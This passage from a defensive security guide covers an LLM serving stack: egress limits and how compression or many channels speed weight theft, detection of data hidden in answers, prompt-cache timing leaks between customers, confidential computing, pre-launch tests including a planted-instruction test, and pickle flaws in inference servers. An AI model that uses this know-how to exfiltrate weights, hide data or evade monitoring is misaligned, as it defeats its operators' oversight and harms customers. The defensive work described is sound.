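*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) explains the principle behind such limits. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, an attacker cannot have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the network, whatever method they used. A limit on the transfer rate therefore sets a minimum time for stealing a given amount of data. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so copying it at 10 megabits a second takes 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days.

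The invented company could set a lower limit, because text is small. If the workers produce 100,000 answers a day at 4 kilobytes each, they send an average of about 0.04 megabits a second. A limit of 1 megabit a second would leave plenty of room even if peak traffic were ten times the average, and copying a terabyte at that rate would take about 93 days. The limit should apply only to traffic leaving the workers, because customers also download whole documents through the gateway.

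Several things can make the protection much weaker than these figures suggest.

| What the intruder copies | Total rate | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1-terabyte model | 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days |
| The same model, compressed 16 times | 10 megabits a second | 13.9 hours |
| 1-terabyte model through eight channels | 80 megabits a second | 27.8 hours |
| Compressed model through eight channels | 80 megabits a second | 1.7 hours |
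| 50-gigabyte model | 10 megabits a second | 11.1 hours |
| One 200-kilobyte lease | 10 megabits a second | 0.16 seconds |

Companies compress models so that they run efficiently, but a thief can accept a file that doesn't run until further training repairs it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this allows compression of 16 to 100 times, which could cut the time a theft takes from months to days.

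The evidence is stronger for the lower end of that range. A 1.5-billion-parameter model compressed roughly 16 times scored 54.9% on a general-knowledge test after repair training, compared with 56.5% originally. A 7-billion-parameter model compressed about ten times fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, though it received much less repair training. The higher compression figures are based on how closely a larger model's compressed weights matched the originals, not on how well the model performed afterwards. A defender should still plan for compression of at least 16 times, since thieves who care about the model can pay for more training.

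Slowing a theft helps only if someone notices it, and compression leaves less time for that. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance of detection each day. If that chance were 20%, an intruder who needed 9.3 days would escape detection about 13% of the time, compared with about 88% for one who needed 13.9 hours.

An attacker can get around a per-machine limit by sending data through several machines at once. Eight workers limited to 10 megabits per second each can together send 80 megabits per second. The problem is much bigger for large providers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) gives the example of 10,000 servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights, which could be over before anyone can intervene. The limit therefore has to cover total traffic, and the system should cut off unusual traffic automatically instead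 of waiting for an engineer to read an alert.

Services that produce images, audio or video need higher limits on outbound data than text services, which would let an intruder send out more data. Brown and colleagues suggest putting the language model on separate servers from the systems that generate other media. The connection out of the language model's servers can then stay slow, even though customers receive large files from the other systems.

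A provider can also check that its answers contain only what the model would have written. Rinberg and colleagues propose a method in which a separate server repeats the model's calculation with the same random seed and looks for words that the model was unlikely to choose. The match is never perfect because machines differ slightly, so an intruder could still hide a little data in the answers. In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, the method left less than 0.5% of the traffic available for hiding data. For a service that sends 1,000 gigabytes a day, that is less than 5 gigabytes, so stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. The method assumes that the intruder has not also compromised the checking server.

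Defenders can use compression too. Rinberg and colleagues had a model rewrite its answers as briefly as possible and then compressed the results, which reduced the answers to about 3% of their original size. Weights are generally harder to compress than text, so a provider could use this method to set tighter limits. The researchers tested it on mathematics and coding problems, where it is easy to tell whether a shorter answer is still correct. A shorter answer about a lease might leave out an important exception, so the invented company should probably keep the full text and accept a slightly higher limit.

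### Anthropic's limits on outgoing data

In May 2025, Anthropic reported that it had introduced "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls on the environments that hold its model weights. They were among more than 100 new security controls for ASL-3, a set of protections for its more capable models. Anthropic said many of these followed established practice but called the bandwidth controls more experimental. It hoped eventually to lower the bandwidth limits enough to make stealing the weights undetected very difficult, even for an attacker who had compromised much of the company. Setting the limits had already forced it to work out how data was leaving its systems, which helped with detecting attacks.

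That side benefit may be the best reason for a smaller company to copy the idea. The invented company has to find out how much data each program normally sends before it can choose a limit, and doing so may reveal connections that nobody had listed.

Anthropic has kept its egress bandwidth limits, which were among the ten weight-security controls in its August risk report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). The public version of Anthropic's report omits caveats about six of the ten controls without identifying them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the egress limits have important exceptions. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections but notes that specifics may change. These protections are not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers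 who use previously unknown flaws.

Anthropic is now moving towards stronger separation. In 2025, it said it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which are cut off from outside networks. In May 2026, its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* expressed doubt that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By 19 October, Anthropic had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". It had also built a prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights, and begun signing all internal traffic that carries model text. The signing has caught one rare, harmless error.

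These accounts show that a leading developer considers egress limits worth keeping, but not how well the limits work. Anthropic has not published the rate it allows or the results of an attempted theft under the limits. A customer's own network rules also may not cover theft through its computing provider. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a company's weights are at most as secure as the computing providers that host them. Someone with enough access at the provider might be able to copy the weights without using the company's outbound gateway. The invented company rents its machines, so it has the same problem.

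### Delays, certificates and outages

Users notice if an answer is slow to start. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026) says that interactive services have strict limits on the time to the first piece of output, but that earlier surveys have largely ignored the trade-off between security and serving speed. The figures below are therefore assumptions, which the invented company should replace with its own measurements.

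Suppose each check takes 5 milliseconds and the lease question goes through four, for a total of 20 milliseconds. Three new authenticated connections at 10 milliseconds each would bring the total to 50, which is 5% of a one-second target. Reusing connections would remove most of the extra 30 milliseconds. An agent that makes 50 searches in a row, with one check each, would wait a quarter of a second for the checks.

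Occasional slow checks may be a bigger problem than the average delay. If 1% of checks take half a second, about 4% of ordinary questions, with four checks each, will include at least one slow one (1 − 0.99⁴), as will about 40% of the agent's tasks, with 50 checks each (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The enforcement program can save time by storing recent decisions and reusing them, but they may be out of date. If it stores them for 60 seconds, a worker that the company has just blocked could continue for up to a minute.

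An expired certificate can stop a program that is otherwise working. Engineers have 12 hours to repair a failed renewal if a certificate lasts 24 hours and renews after 12, but only 30 minutes if it lasts one hour and renews halfway through. The shorter certificate is less useful to a thief, but it makes an outage more likely. The company should send an alert when a renewal fails, well before the certificate expires, and spread renewals out so that the eight inference workers don't all fail together. Clock errors can also cause failures. If the database's clock is 90 seconds fast, every 60-second note from the gateway will look expired.

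The identity and policy services are probably the largest new risk to reliability, because most of the system depends on them. If each is available 99.9% of the time, each is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and some requests fail for about 86 minutes if the outages don't overlap. Running several copies helps with broken machines but not with a faulty rule sent to every copy.

When the policy service is down, the retrieval database should refuse requests, because allowing them would give an intruder a reason to cause an outage. An outage of the identity service can be less abrupt, because programs can keep working until their credentials expire. Document processing would stop within 15 minutes, while inference workers, whose certificates last longer, would continue. But a worker that restarted during the outage could not get a new identity, so engineers should avoid releasing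 software until the service recovers.

### Does existing zero-trust guidance cover AI?

A good deal supports the view that ordinary zero-trust guidance is enough for AI systems because they are software. In the Hugging Face breach, ordinary access limits stopped the agents where those limits had been set carefully. The Mandiant team took control of the chatbot's database server through an exposed address. It used SQL injection, a type of flaw that has affected websites for decades, and did not need a weakness in the model. One lesson Daniels and Muneer draw is to apply normal security testing and vulnerability scans to everything an AI application uses.

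*Zero Trust for AI Systems* (2026) argues that NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* does not mention model files, the origin of training data or threats that arise while a model answers requests, and that later publications in the series do not fill these gaps. It proposes separate layers of checks for data, the model supply chain, the pipeline and inference. For each type of threat, it lists the evidence an auditor should be able to see, such as signatures on model files and logs of tool permissions.

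The first tenet of NIST's 2020 *Zero Trust Architecture* covers every data source and computing service. That includes a store of model files, so the document's principles may still apply even though it doesn't mention such files. The store can check that an inference worker is allowed to load a model, but this doesn't show whether the file is the one the company approved. The worker also has to check the file's signature against the approved release before loading it. Software companies have signed programs this way for years, so this check is missing from zero-trust guidance more than from ordinary security practice.

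The critics have a stronger case on training data and inference. A signature can show where a dataset came from, but not that it is safe. *Zero Trust for AI Systems* cites research showing that a relatively small number of poisoned examples could plant hidden behaviour in a model under certain conditions. At inference time, an access rule provides no basis for blocking a genuine customer's lease agreement, even if the document contains hidden instructions.

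Zero trust can still limit what happens next, because the model can access only what the user and the task require. *Zero Trust for AI Systems* proposes a framework that would add input checks and output filters, but it demonstrates the framework with a scenario and does not compare it with ordinary controls against real attacks. The ordinary guidance is enough for the invented company to decide who and what may reach each part of the service, but not whether the model's answers are safe to act on. The reminder feature should therefore wait for the user's approval even when every check has passed.

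## Keeping customers' data apart on shared accelerators

The retrieval database gives an inference worker only the passages belonging to the customer who asked the question. But those passages then share an accelerator chip with other customers' questions and documents, where none of the network checks work.

### Why serving software mixes customers' requests

A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the accelerator has to read the model's weights from its memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic. Inference servers therefore use batching, which means reading the weights once to produce the next token of many answers. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured the effect on a machine with eight B200 accelerators. It produced about 173 tokens a second with one request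 at a time and 6,042 with 128 at once, about 35 times as many.

The second saving comes from the key-value cache. While a model reads a prompt, it calculates intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, and uses them again for every token it writes. The server stores these results instead of recalculating them, but they take up a lot of space. *Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of 400 kilobytes per token for one 13-billion-parameter model, so a 5,000-token prompt would need 2 gigabytes.

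The server can also reuse these results between requests. If two prompts begin with the same text, the results for that text are the same, so the server can start where the prompts differ. Every prompt in the invented service begins with the company's own instructions to the model, so reuse saves work on every question. According to *CachePrune* (2026), turning off sharing between users can make the first token of an answer up to 14 times slower for a 10,000-token prompt.

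### Three ways for data to cross

The simplest leak is a software error. In 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because a caching bug let some users see other users' chat titles and histories. Inference servers do similar bookkeeping for the accelerator's memory, including a table of which cache blocks belong to which request. Shi and colleagues took over an outdated version of the inference server vLLM and made it use the first request's blocks for every request. When two test users introduced themselves as Alice and Bob, both received a reply that began "Hello, Alice!" The leak happened entirely inside the accelerator, so checks on files or database queries would not detect it.

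Data can also leak through reused memory. When a request ends, a server may mark the request's memory as free without erasing it, because erasing takes time. A program that reads a block before writing anything to it could then get the previous customer's data. Erasing memory before another customer's process can use it prevents this.

Response times can leak data even when the software works as intended. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, found that with a 7-billion-parameter model, the first token of the response to a cached prompt arrived in 22% of the usual time. Suppose a customer of the invented service has a copy of a leaked merger agreement and asks about it. If the answer starts unusually fast, someone else has probably just asked about the same document. The prompts have to match from the first token, so this method works much better for confirming a known text than for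 discovering an unknown one.

### The 2025 audit of prompt caching

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) checked whether commercial services leaked information this way. In September and October 2024, they tested 17 providers, using one of their own accounts as the victim and another as the attacker.

The victim sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, which no real user would have sent. The attacker then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and measured the time to the first token. For comparison, the attacker also timed completely new random prompts. The researchers collected 250 timings of each kind, in random order, and compared them with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two distributions:

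D = max over t of [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)]

Here F(t) is the share of replies that arrived within t seconds. Without caching, the two sets of timings should be similar, so D should be small. The researchers reported caching only if a D as large as the one they measured had less than a 1 in 100 million chance of arising without it. They tested for caching first within one account, then between users in the same organisation, and finally between organisations.

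They found caching at eight of the 17 providers, and seven of those shared a cache among all their customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI, customers shared the cache for a model that turns text into numbers for searching. The OpenAI chat model they tested shared its cache only within an organisation, as the documentation said. The test could miss caching. DeepSeek's replies reported cache hits that the timings did not reveal, although DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate.

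Gu and colleagues could not reconstruct an unknown prompt token by token. One wrong guess invalidates every later one, and each guess is cached, so a second attempt may get a fast response only because of the first.

### What providers changed, and how gateways undid it

The researchers reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and waited at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation, and OpenAI fixed the affected model before publication.

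Fahey (2026) ran a similar test in late 2025 for *CacheProbe* and found no cache sharing between accounts at OpenAI, Groq or Fireworks. The Fireworks result is the best evidence of improvement because the earlier audit had found global sharing there. That audit had found no caching at Groq and no global sharing in the OpenAI chat model that Fahey tested.

But the sharing returned when Fahey sent requests through OpenRouter, a company that forwards customers' requests to many providers. OpenRouter used its own credentials, so each provider treated all of OpenRouter's customers as one organisation. The sharing stopped when customers supplied their own provider keys.

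In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in five open-source gateways. None gave each customer a separate provider credential by default. When customers shared a credential, all five gateways let one customer detect another's cached prompts at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Doing so did not require measuring response times, because the providers report in their replies how many tokens came from the cache.

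Sun and colleagues also used that count to recover unknown text. On one commercial route, they recovered eight consecutive words from another test account, choosing from four candidates for each word. The experiment took 258 requests, including controls, although there were 4⁸ = 65,536 possible sequences. With 2,048 candidates for each word, the same procedure would take 98,370 requests. An attack that seemed impractical in 2024 therefore works under favourable conditions, but limits on requests still make it much harder.

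The invented company runs its own model, so it controls the cache. If it switched to a hosted model, its gateway would have the same problem as OpenRouter. Anthropic's direct service keeps a separate cache for each workspace but allows only 100 workspaces per organisation, too few for 200 customers. OpenAI separates caches only by organisation.

### A separate cache for each customer

To find stored results, an inference server typically divides a prompt into blocks and gives each block a lookup key that depends on all the text before it:

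k₁ = H(block 1), k₂ = H(k₁, block 2), k₃ = H(k₂, block 3)

H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. If the server adds a secret value called a salt at one point in this chain, every later key changes. Two customers with different salts can then upload the same lease without finding each other's stored results. vLLM has a setting for this. The company should use HMAC to calculate the salt from the customer's name in the gateway's signed note, and ignore any salt in the customer's request. Otherwise, an attacker who knew another customer's salt could send it.

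The cost depends heavily on where the salt is placed. A salt at the start of the prompt would force the server to store a separate copy of the common instructions for every customer. Sun and colleagues modelled this by replaying 5,713 requests, each preceded by the public instructions of an AI agent. Complete separation raised the cost to between 2.29 and 3.14 times the original, while adding the salt just after the public instructions raised it by only 1.7 to 2.5%. Addagada estimates that a similar arrangement keeps 93% of caching's benefit, though the defence ran only in simulation. The server has to treat a block as private if it contains both the end of the public text and the start of the private text.

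Gu and colleagues expected separate caches to keep most of the savings because strangers rarely send long prompts that begin the same way. That may be true of ordinary chat, but it isn't true of services that put the same thousands of tokens of instructions before every question.

Providers can instead delay fast replies so that they look like slow ones. *Mirage* (2026) points out that hiding the difference completely means delaying every cached reply until about the time of the slowest uncached ones. The provider would still save computing time, but users would lose all the speed gained from caching. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) describes rate limits as a complementary defence, since they slow an attacker's guessing, but strict limits also hinder legitimate users.

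With one salt per customer, employees of the same customer can still detect each other's prompts. For a law firm whose teams must keep secrets from one another, the salt should also depend on the user.

### Separate processes, virtual machines and hardware

Separate caches depend on the inference server applying the salt correctly, and they don't protect customers' data once an intruder controls the server. Stronger separation costs more, mainly because customers can no longer share a batch or a copy of the weights.

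| Separation | What it stops | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate caches in one process | Customers testing each other's cached text | Bugs in the inference server, or an intruder who controls it | A few per cent, if customers share the public instructions |
| Separate processes on one machine | Most mix-ups inside the inference server | An intruder who controls the operating system or accelerator driver | A copy of the weights for each customer, and smaller batches |
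| Separate virtual machines | An intruder in one operating system reaching another | Flaws in the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, and leaks through shared chips | An operating system and a fixed share of an accelerator for each customer |
| Separate hardware | Leaks through shared chips and memory | Stolen credentials, flaws in the gateway, and the cloud provider's own access | Machines that stand idle when their customer is not using them |

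A B200 has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory. If the model takes up 50 gigabytes, three separate processes fit on one accelerator and leave 33 gigabytes for all their caches. The company could instead start a process only when a customer needs one, but Noor and colleagues say such cold starts take tens of seconds to minutes, too long for someone waiting to hear about a lease.

Some accelerators can be split into fixed slices, each for a different virtual machine. NVIDIA calls this Multi-Instance GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) cites research that found weaknesses in the isolation between slices, so a company shouldn't assume that slices keep customers' data apart as well as separate hardware would.

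### GIFT: tracking who owns the data

Shi and colleagues designed GIFT to keep the efficiency of batching while checking whose data each calculation uses. A small trusted program called the monitor runs in its own virtual machine and has sole control of the accelerators. The inference server handles only encrypted text and sends each calculation to the monitor, which decrypts the input, runs the calculation and encrypts the result with the data owner's key. If a bug sent one customer's answer to another, the recipient could not read it.

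Encryption alone would not stop a compromised server from requesting a calculation that mixes Alice's data into Bob's answer. The monitor therefore records who owns each part of the accelerator's memory, and three mechanisms make this fast enough to use:

- **Ownership segmentation.** One customer's data usually occupies continuous stretches of memory, so the monitor records an owner for each stretch instead of each number.
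- **Static flow analysis.** The small programs that run on an accelerator, called kernels, have few branches. Developers can work out in advance how data moves through each kernel and write a rule for it.
- **Decoupled flow tracking.** The ordinary processor applies these rules while the accelerator is still busy with earlier kernels, so the accelerator rarely has to wait.

Shi and colleagues give the example of a kernel that adds the same list of numbers to each of B rows of H values. Tracking every instruction would take 7 × B × H operations, but their rule takes 2B + 1. For 32 rows of 4,096 values, that is 65 operations instead of 917,504. The monitor blocks a kernel from starting if it would mix two owners' data or read memory with no recorded owner, which also deals with leftover data.

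GIFT assumes that an attacker may control the inference server but not the operating system or hypervisor. A second version, GIFT-CC, uses confidential computing so that it doesn't have to trust those either. Neither version protects against attempts to overload the service, incorrect answers, or side channels such as response times. Because of the side channels, a service using GIFT would still need separate caches.

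GIFT reduced throughput by at most 4.1% when the researchers added it to two serving systems, vLLM and DistServe, on a machine with eight NVIDIA A800 accelerators. GIFT-CC, on a machine with a single H100, reduced throughput by up to 6.7%, or 10.7% with speculative decoding, in which a quick method drafts tokens for the main model to check. An earlier system that tracked data by adding code to the kernels made programs 2.5 to 5.7 times slower.

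The invented company would have trouble adopting GIFT before launch. GIFT's developers have written rules for 29 families of kernels, partly by hand, and any other kernel needs a new rule. The design also has users' devices convert text to tokens and encrypt it, so the inference server never receives readable text. The company's service adds retrieved passages to each question, so the company would have to move that step into a trusted program.

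### Confidential computing, step by step

The company also has to consider its cloud provider, which controls the hypervisor and could in principle read customers' text or copy the weights. Confidential computing uses hardware to protect data from whoever operates the machine, even while a program is using it. On a machine with an Intel processor and NVIDIA accelerators, it works roughly like this:

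1. The processor starts a confidential virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that the hypervisor never has. The accelerator starts in a confidential mode, and the two encrypt the traffic between them.
2. As the virtual machine loads its software, the processor calculates a measurement, a hash that would change if anyone had altered that software.
3. A key service sends the machine a random number. The processor returns a signed report, called an attestation, that contains the number and the measurement. The accelerator signs a report of its own. The random number stops an intruder from reusing an old report.
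4. The key service checks that the signatures trace back to Intel and NVIDIA, and that the measurements match a release the company has approved.
5. If everything matches, the key service sends the decryption key in a form that only this virtual machine can read. The worker then decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

In the hypothetical service, the hardware security module already checks a worker's identity before it returns the key to the weights. It could also require an attestation, so that someone who took over the control plane and started an altered worker would not get the key. Two people should approve changes to the list of accepted measurements, because adding a release to it gives that release access to the weights.

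### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for a phone. Before sending a request, the phone checks the server's attestation against a public log of the software Apple has published. The server keeps no user data after answering, and only approved fields from its logs can leave it.

The service originally ran on Apple's own chips in its own data centres. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it would also run on Google Cloud, using Intel processors, NVIDIA accelerators and Google's Titan security chip. NVIDIA and Google Cloud say the accelerators are from the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Smaller companies can rent similar protection from Google Cloud, which also offers confidential virtual machines with a single H100.

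Apple says it supplements confidential computing with other protections. It keeps a permanent record of all the Google hardware in the service and requires attestation based on at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data. It also restarts shared inference software frequently and holds attested keys in a separate confidential virtual machine, isolated from outside input. The invented company could copy those last two measures, but it has no practical way to keep a record of Google's hardware. Apple itself said in June that it would add protections gradually over the summer.

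### How much slower is it?

Measured performance losses from running accelerators in confidential mode range from about 1% to 40%, depending largely on the software and the length of the answers. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that throughput fell by 4 to 8% on H100 accelerators. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found larger losses with two models on a single H100. The first token took 21.8% longer for one model and 27.8% longer for the other, and throughput fell by 15% and 17.5%. They give the throughput gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because they calculate them relative to the slower, confidential mode. They suggest reserving 15 to 25% more capacity as a starting point.

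On B200 accelerators, Asad and Grunseid measured losses of 1 to 3% with a good configuration and 30 to 40% with standard software. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low figures, but they also explain what causes the slowdown. The calculations are hardly slower, but sending an instruction to the accelerator takes about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5. In an artificial test with 181 instructions per step, each step took 2.41 times as long, but only 1.04 times as long once the software bundled the instructions.

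Traffic between accelerators causes a further performance loss, mostly while the model processes the prompt, so the percentage loss is greatest for short answers. With 1,024-token prompts, the loss was 14.4% for 256-token answers and about 1% for 2,048-token answers. The invented service's answers average 4 kilobytes, or roughly 1,000 tokens, for which the loss was between 5 and 7%. Asad and Grunseid did not measure start-up or attestation time, which matters if the company replaces workers often. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that the penalty on an H200 is also highest for small batches, so the loss may be greater when the service receives few requests.

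### What confidential computing does not protect

Attestation identifies the software on a machine but does not show that the software is safe. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (July 2026) described a flaw in the program that sets up Private Cloud Compute servers. An attacker who supplied the configuration could write files with full administrator rights and redirect the server's monitoring data. Two checks might have prevented this, but one was an empty function in the published source code and the other was optional.

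The flaw was in Apple's own code, so confirming that a server ran that code would not have revealed it. Apple's openness helped, because the researcher found the flaw in a test environment that Apple provides, and received $150,000 for it. When the invented company fixes a flaw like this, it has to remove the old release from its approved list. Otherwise an intruder could start the old version and still receive the keys.

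Encrypted memory also doesn't prevent leaks through response times. Two customers who share a confidential worker can test for each other's cached prompts as easily as on an ordinary one, unless their caches are separate. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* lists other side channels in accelerators, including electromagnetic signals and the chip's own caches, and notes that fixing processor-side flaws depends on timely firmware updates.

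Finally, the customer has to trust the hardware maker. *PAL*M* (2026), which builds on Intel and NVIDIA's technology, assumes that their hardware works correctly and does not cover physical attacks. Someone who stole a manufacturer's signing key could forge an attestation for a machine with no protection. Apple's requirement for two independent vendors makes that harder, but a small company will probably have to accept the risk.

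### Choices for the invented service

The company can have most of its 200 customers share workers and offer a dedicated worker to the few whose documents someone might pay a lot to see, such as a law firm that handles mergers. With eight workers for 200 customers, each worker serves 25 on average. A customer with its own worker therefore costs about 25 times as much to serve, or 50 times with a spare, and the company has to charge accordingly.

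Confidential computing makes sense for high-sensitivity customers from the start. Before extending it to ordinary customers, the company should measure the slowdown with its own prompts. If the slowdown is below 10%, I would turn on confidential computing for every worker, because it also protects the licensed weights from the cloud provider.

| Decision | Ordinary customers | High-sensitivity customers |
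|---|---|---|
| Inference workers | Shared, with requests from different customers in the same batch | One worker and one spare for each customer, on separate hardware |
| Key-value cache | One salt per customer, added after the public instructions | One salt per user, added after the public instructions |
| Accelerator memory | Cleared before another process uses it | Cleared, and the machine rebuilt before another customer uses it |
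| Confidential computing | On if the measured slowdown is below 10% | Always on, with no keys released before attestation |
| Extra cost | About 2% for separate caches, plus any slowdown from confidential computing | About 50 times the hardware, plus 5 to 7% for confidential computing |
| Main remaining risk | A flaw in the inference server that exposes one customer's text to another | A flaw in the approved software or the hardware |

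## What to test before launch, layer by layer

The invented company has chosen its access rules, network limits and separate caches, but a mistake in any of them could go unnoticed until an intruder finds it. The company should therefore test each part of the service before running a full attack exercise. These tests are quicker than an exercise, and they let the company fix simple faults that would otherwise use up the red team's time.

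### A coverage table for the invented service

The last column of the table lists false passes, results that look like success but leave the question unanswered. All the tests use made-up customers and documents.

| Layer | Question | Test | Evidence of a pass | Common false pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway and APIs | Can one customer use another's access? | Sign in as one customer and request another's documents at every address the gateway answers | A refusal each time, with the reason in the log | Testers try only the addresses in the documentation |
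| Inference server | Can other programs use it without credentials? | List the open ports on a worker and try each from a document worker | Every attempt fails | A scan from the internet finds nothing because the firewall hides the worker |
| Incoming models and datasets | Can a file run code when someone loads it? | Submit a harmless file in a banned format | The loader refuses the file and logs it | The loader checks only the file's name, so a renamed file would get through |
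| Document workers | What can a malicious upload reach? | Give testers control of one worker | They can reach only the current job's file | The worker is idle during the test, so it holds no credentials |
| Retrieval database | Does every search stay within one customer's documents? | Give one customer a document with a made-up phrase and search for it as another | The database log shows that it returned nothing | The database returns the passage but the model leaves it out of the answer |
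| Agent tools | Can text in a document trigger an action? | Hide a harmless instruction in a lease | The tool refuses an action that the user did not approve | The model ignores the instruction, so nothing tests the tool's own check |
| Cluster and accelerator nodes | Can a container take over its machine or read leftover data? | Request a privileged container, and read accelerator memory after another process has used it | The cluster refuses the container, and the memory is blank | The test cluster has stricter rules than the live one |
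| Build pipeline | Can altered software reach the workers? | Change one byte of a signed test release | Workers will not start it | The pipeline reports the bad signature but releases the software anyway |
| Logs and backups | Do secrets and deleted data survive, and can the company restore its systems? | Send a fake key, delete a fake customer, then restore a backup and search it | The restored system works and contains neither | Testers search the live logs but not the backups |

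Three of the tests require a log entry to pass because a harmless outcome can have several causes. If the answer to a question about another customer's lease doesn't contain the made-up phrase, the database may have blocked the search, or the model may have received the passage and not used it. In the second case, the model could reveal the passage in its next answer.

Testers should also pair each request that should be refused with a matching one that should succeed. If their note from the gateway has expired, the database will refuse every request, and the refusal tests will pass even if the access rules are wrong. Testers should first confirm that a customer can find its own document, then repeat the request with only the customer's name changed.

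The deletion test is hard to schedule because the fake key could legitimately remain for 65 days, 30 in text logs and another 35 in backups. The team can get an answer in two days by running the same software on a test copy with both retention periods set to one day.

### ShadowMQ and unsafe deserialisation

Programs serialise data, or turn it into a string of bytes, to send it to another machine or save it in a file. The program that reads the bytes deserialises them, or turns them back into data. A format such as JSON holds only plain values like text and numbers. Pickle, a format built into Python, also stores instructions for rebuilding the original data, and Python carries out those instructions as it reads the bytes. Anyone who can supply the bytes may therefore be able to run their own code on the machine that reads them. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software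 flaws, strongly discourages using pickle for this reason.

In November 2025, Oligo Security reported a group of such flaws, which it named ShadowMQ, in AI serving software. It had found the first in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications with its Llama models. Llama Stack used ZeroMQ, a library for sending messages between programs. The library's Python version has a function that receives a message and unpickles it in one step. Llama Stack used this function on a connection that required no credentials, so anyone who could reach it could take over the server.

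Oligo then found nearly identical code in five other projects, and some of it had been copied. The vulnerable file in SGLang, a widely used inference server, begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM". Modular's Max Server borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo's examples of copying start with vLLM, although The Hacker News called the flaw in Meta's software the root cause. Some projects may have made the mistake independently, since documentation rarely warns about functions like this one.

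| Software | Response | What remained in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON in October 2024 | No known problem |
| vLLM | Made a safe new engine the default | The flaw in versions that still had the old engine |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | Added an HMAC check in May 2025 | Reliance on a secret key |
| Modular Max Server | Replaced pickle with the msgpack format in June 2025 | No known problem |
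| SGLang | Made incomplete fixes | Some of the unsafe code |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve, a research project | None | The original flaw |

Oligo lists vLLM as fixed, but according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017*, an entry in a database of open-source flaws, the maintainers decided not to repair the old engine because it was already off by default and the repair would have been invasive. They advised anyone still using it to run it on a secure network. The flaw affects only systems that split one model across several machines. In versions that still included the old engine, a company with such a system could turn the engine back on for compatibility and become vulnerable, so testers have to check the settings as well as the version number.

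The same pattern recurred in SGLang. In March 2026, CERT/CC described two internal channels that unpickled messages from anyone who could reach them, and version 0.5.10 fixed both. In May, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) added a third, in the scheduler for generating images and other media, which accepted connections from any network by default. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) added a fourth in July. Neither of the later notes listed a patch when it was published. SGLang's maintainers had started moving to msgpack by July, but pickle was still the default.

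A patch usually fixes a flaw where somebody found it, not in other copies of the same code. After an announcement like Oligo's, the invented company should search its own code and the libraries it uses for every place that unpickles data. A vulnerability scan is not enough, because Oligo found that some of these flaws had no entry in the public lists that scanners use.

### Testing the channels users never see

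All the ShadowMQ flaws were on connections between a serving system's own programs. A tester who sends thousands of questions through the gateway might never reach those connections. vLLM's *Security* documentation page warns that all traffic between machines is insecure by default and that operators must put the machines on an isolated network. That traffic includes transfers of the key-value cache, which holds results calculated from customers' prompts.

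A channel may also be open but unused. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016* (2026) describes one that vLLM's main machine opens to every network whenever vLLM runs on several machines, although vLLM needs it only to split a model between them. An engineer who lists the connections the service uses would miss this channel, so the list has to come from checking which channels are open on each machine.

The company's network design allows ten of the 42 possible connections between different kinds of component. Testers can try all 42 and confirm that the other 32 fail. The 42 don't include connections between workers of the same kind, where several of the ShadowMQ flaws were. Eight inference workers have 8 × 7 = 56 possible connections among themselves, counting each direction separately. If every worker runs its own copy of the model, none of these connections is needed, so all 56 should fail.

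The team can run these tests without sending a malicious message. If a document worker can connect to an inference worker's internal port without credentials, the network rule has failed, and the company should fix it before investigating what the port accepts. The team should test with the settings planned for launch, because several of the SGLang flaws appear only when an optional feature is on. It should repeat the tests whenever engineers turn on another optional feature.

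Blocking a port reduces the danger but leaves the flaw in place. If the company later splits a larger model across two workers, they will have to communicate, and if they exchange pickled messages, an intruder who takes over one can take over the other. An HMAC check would reject messages from anyone without the key, but the compromised worker would have the key. Replacing pickle with a data-only format removes this route.

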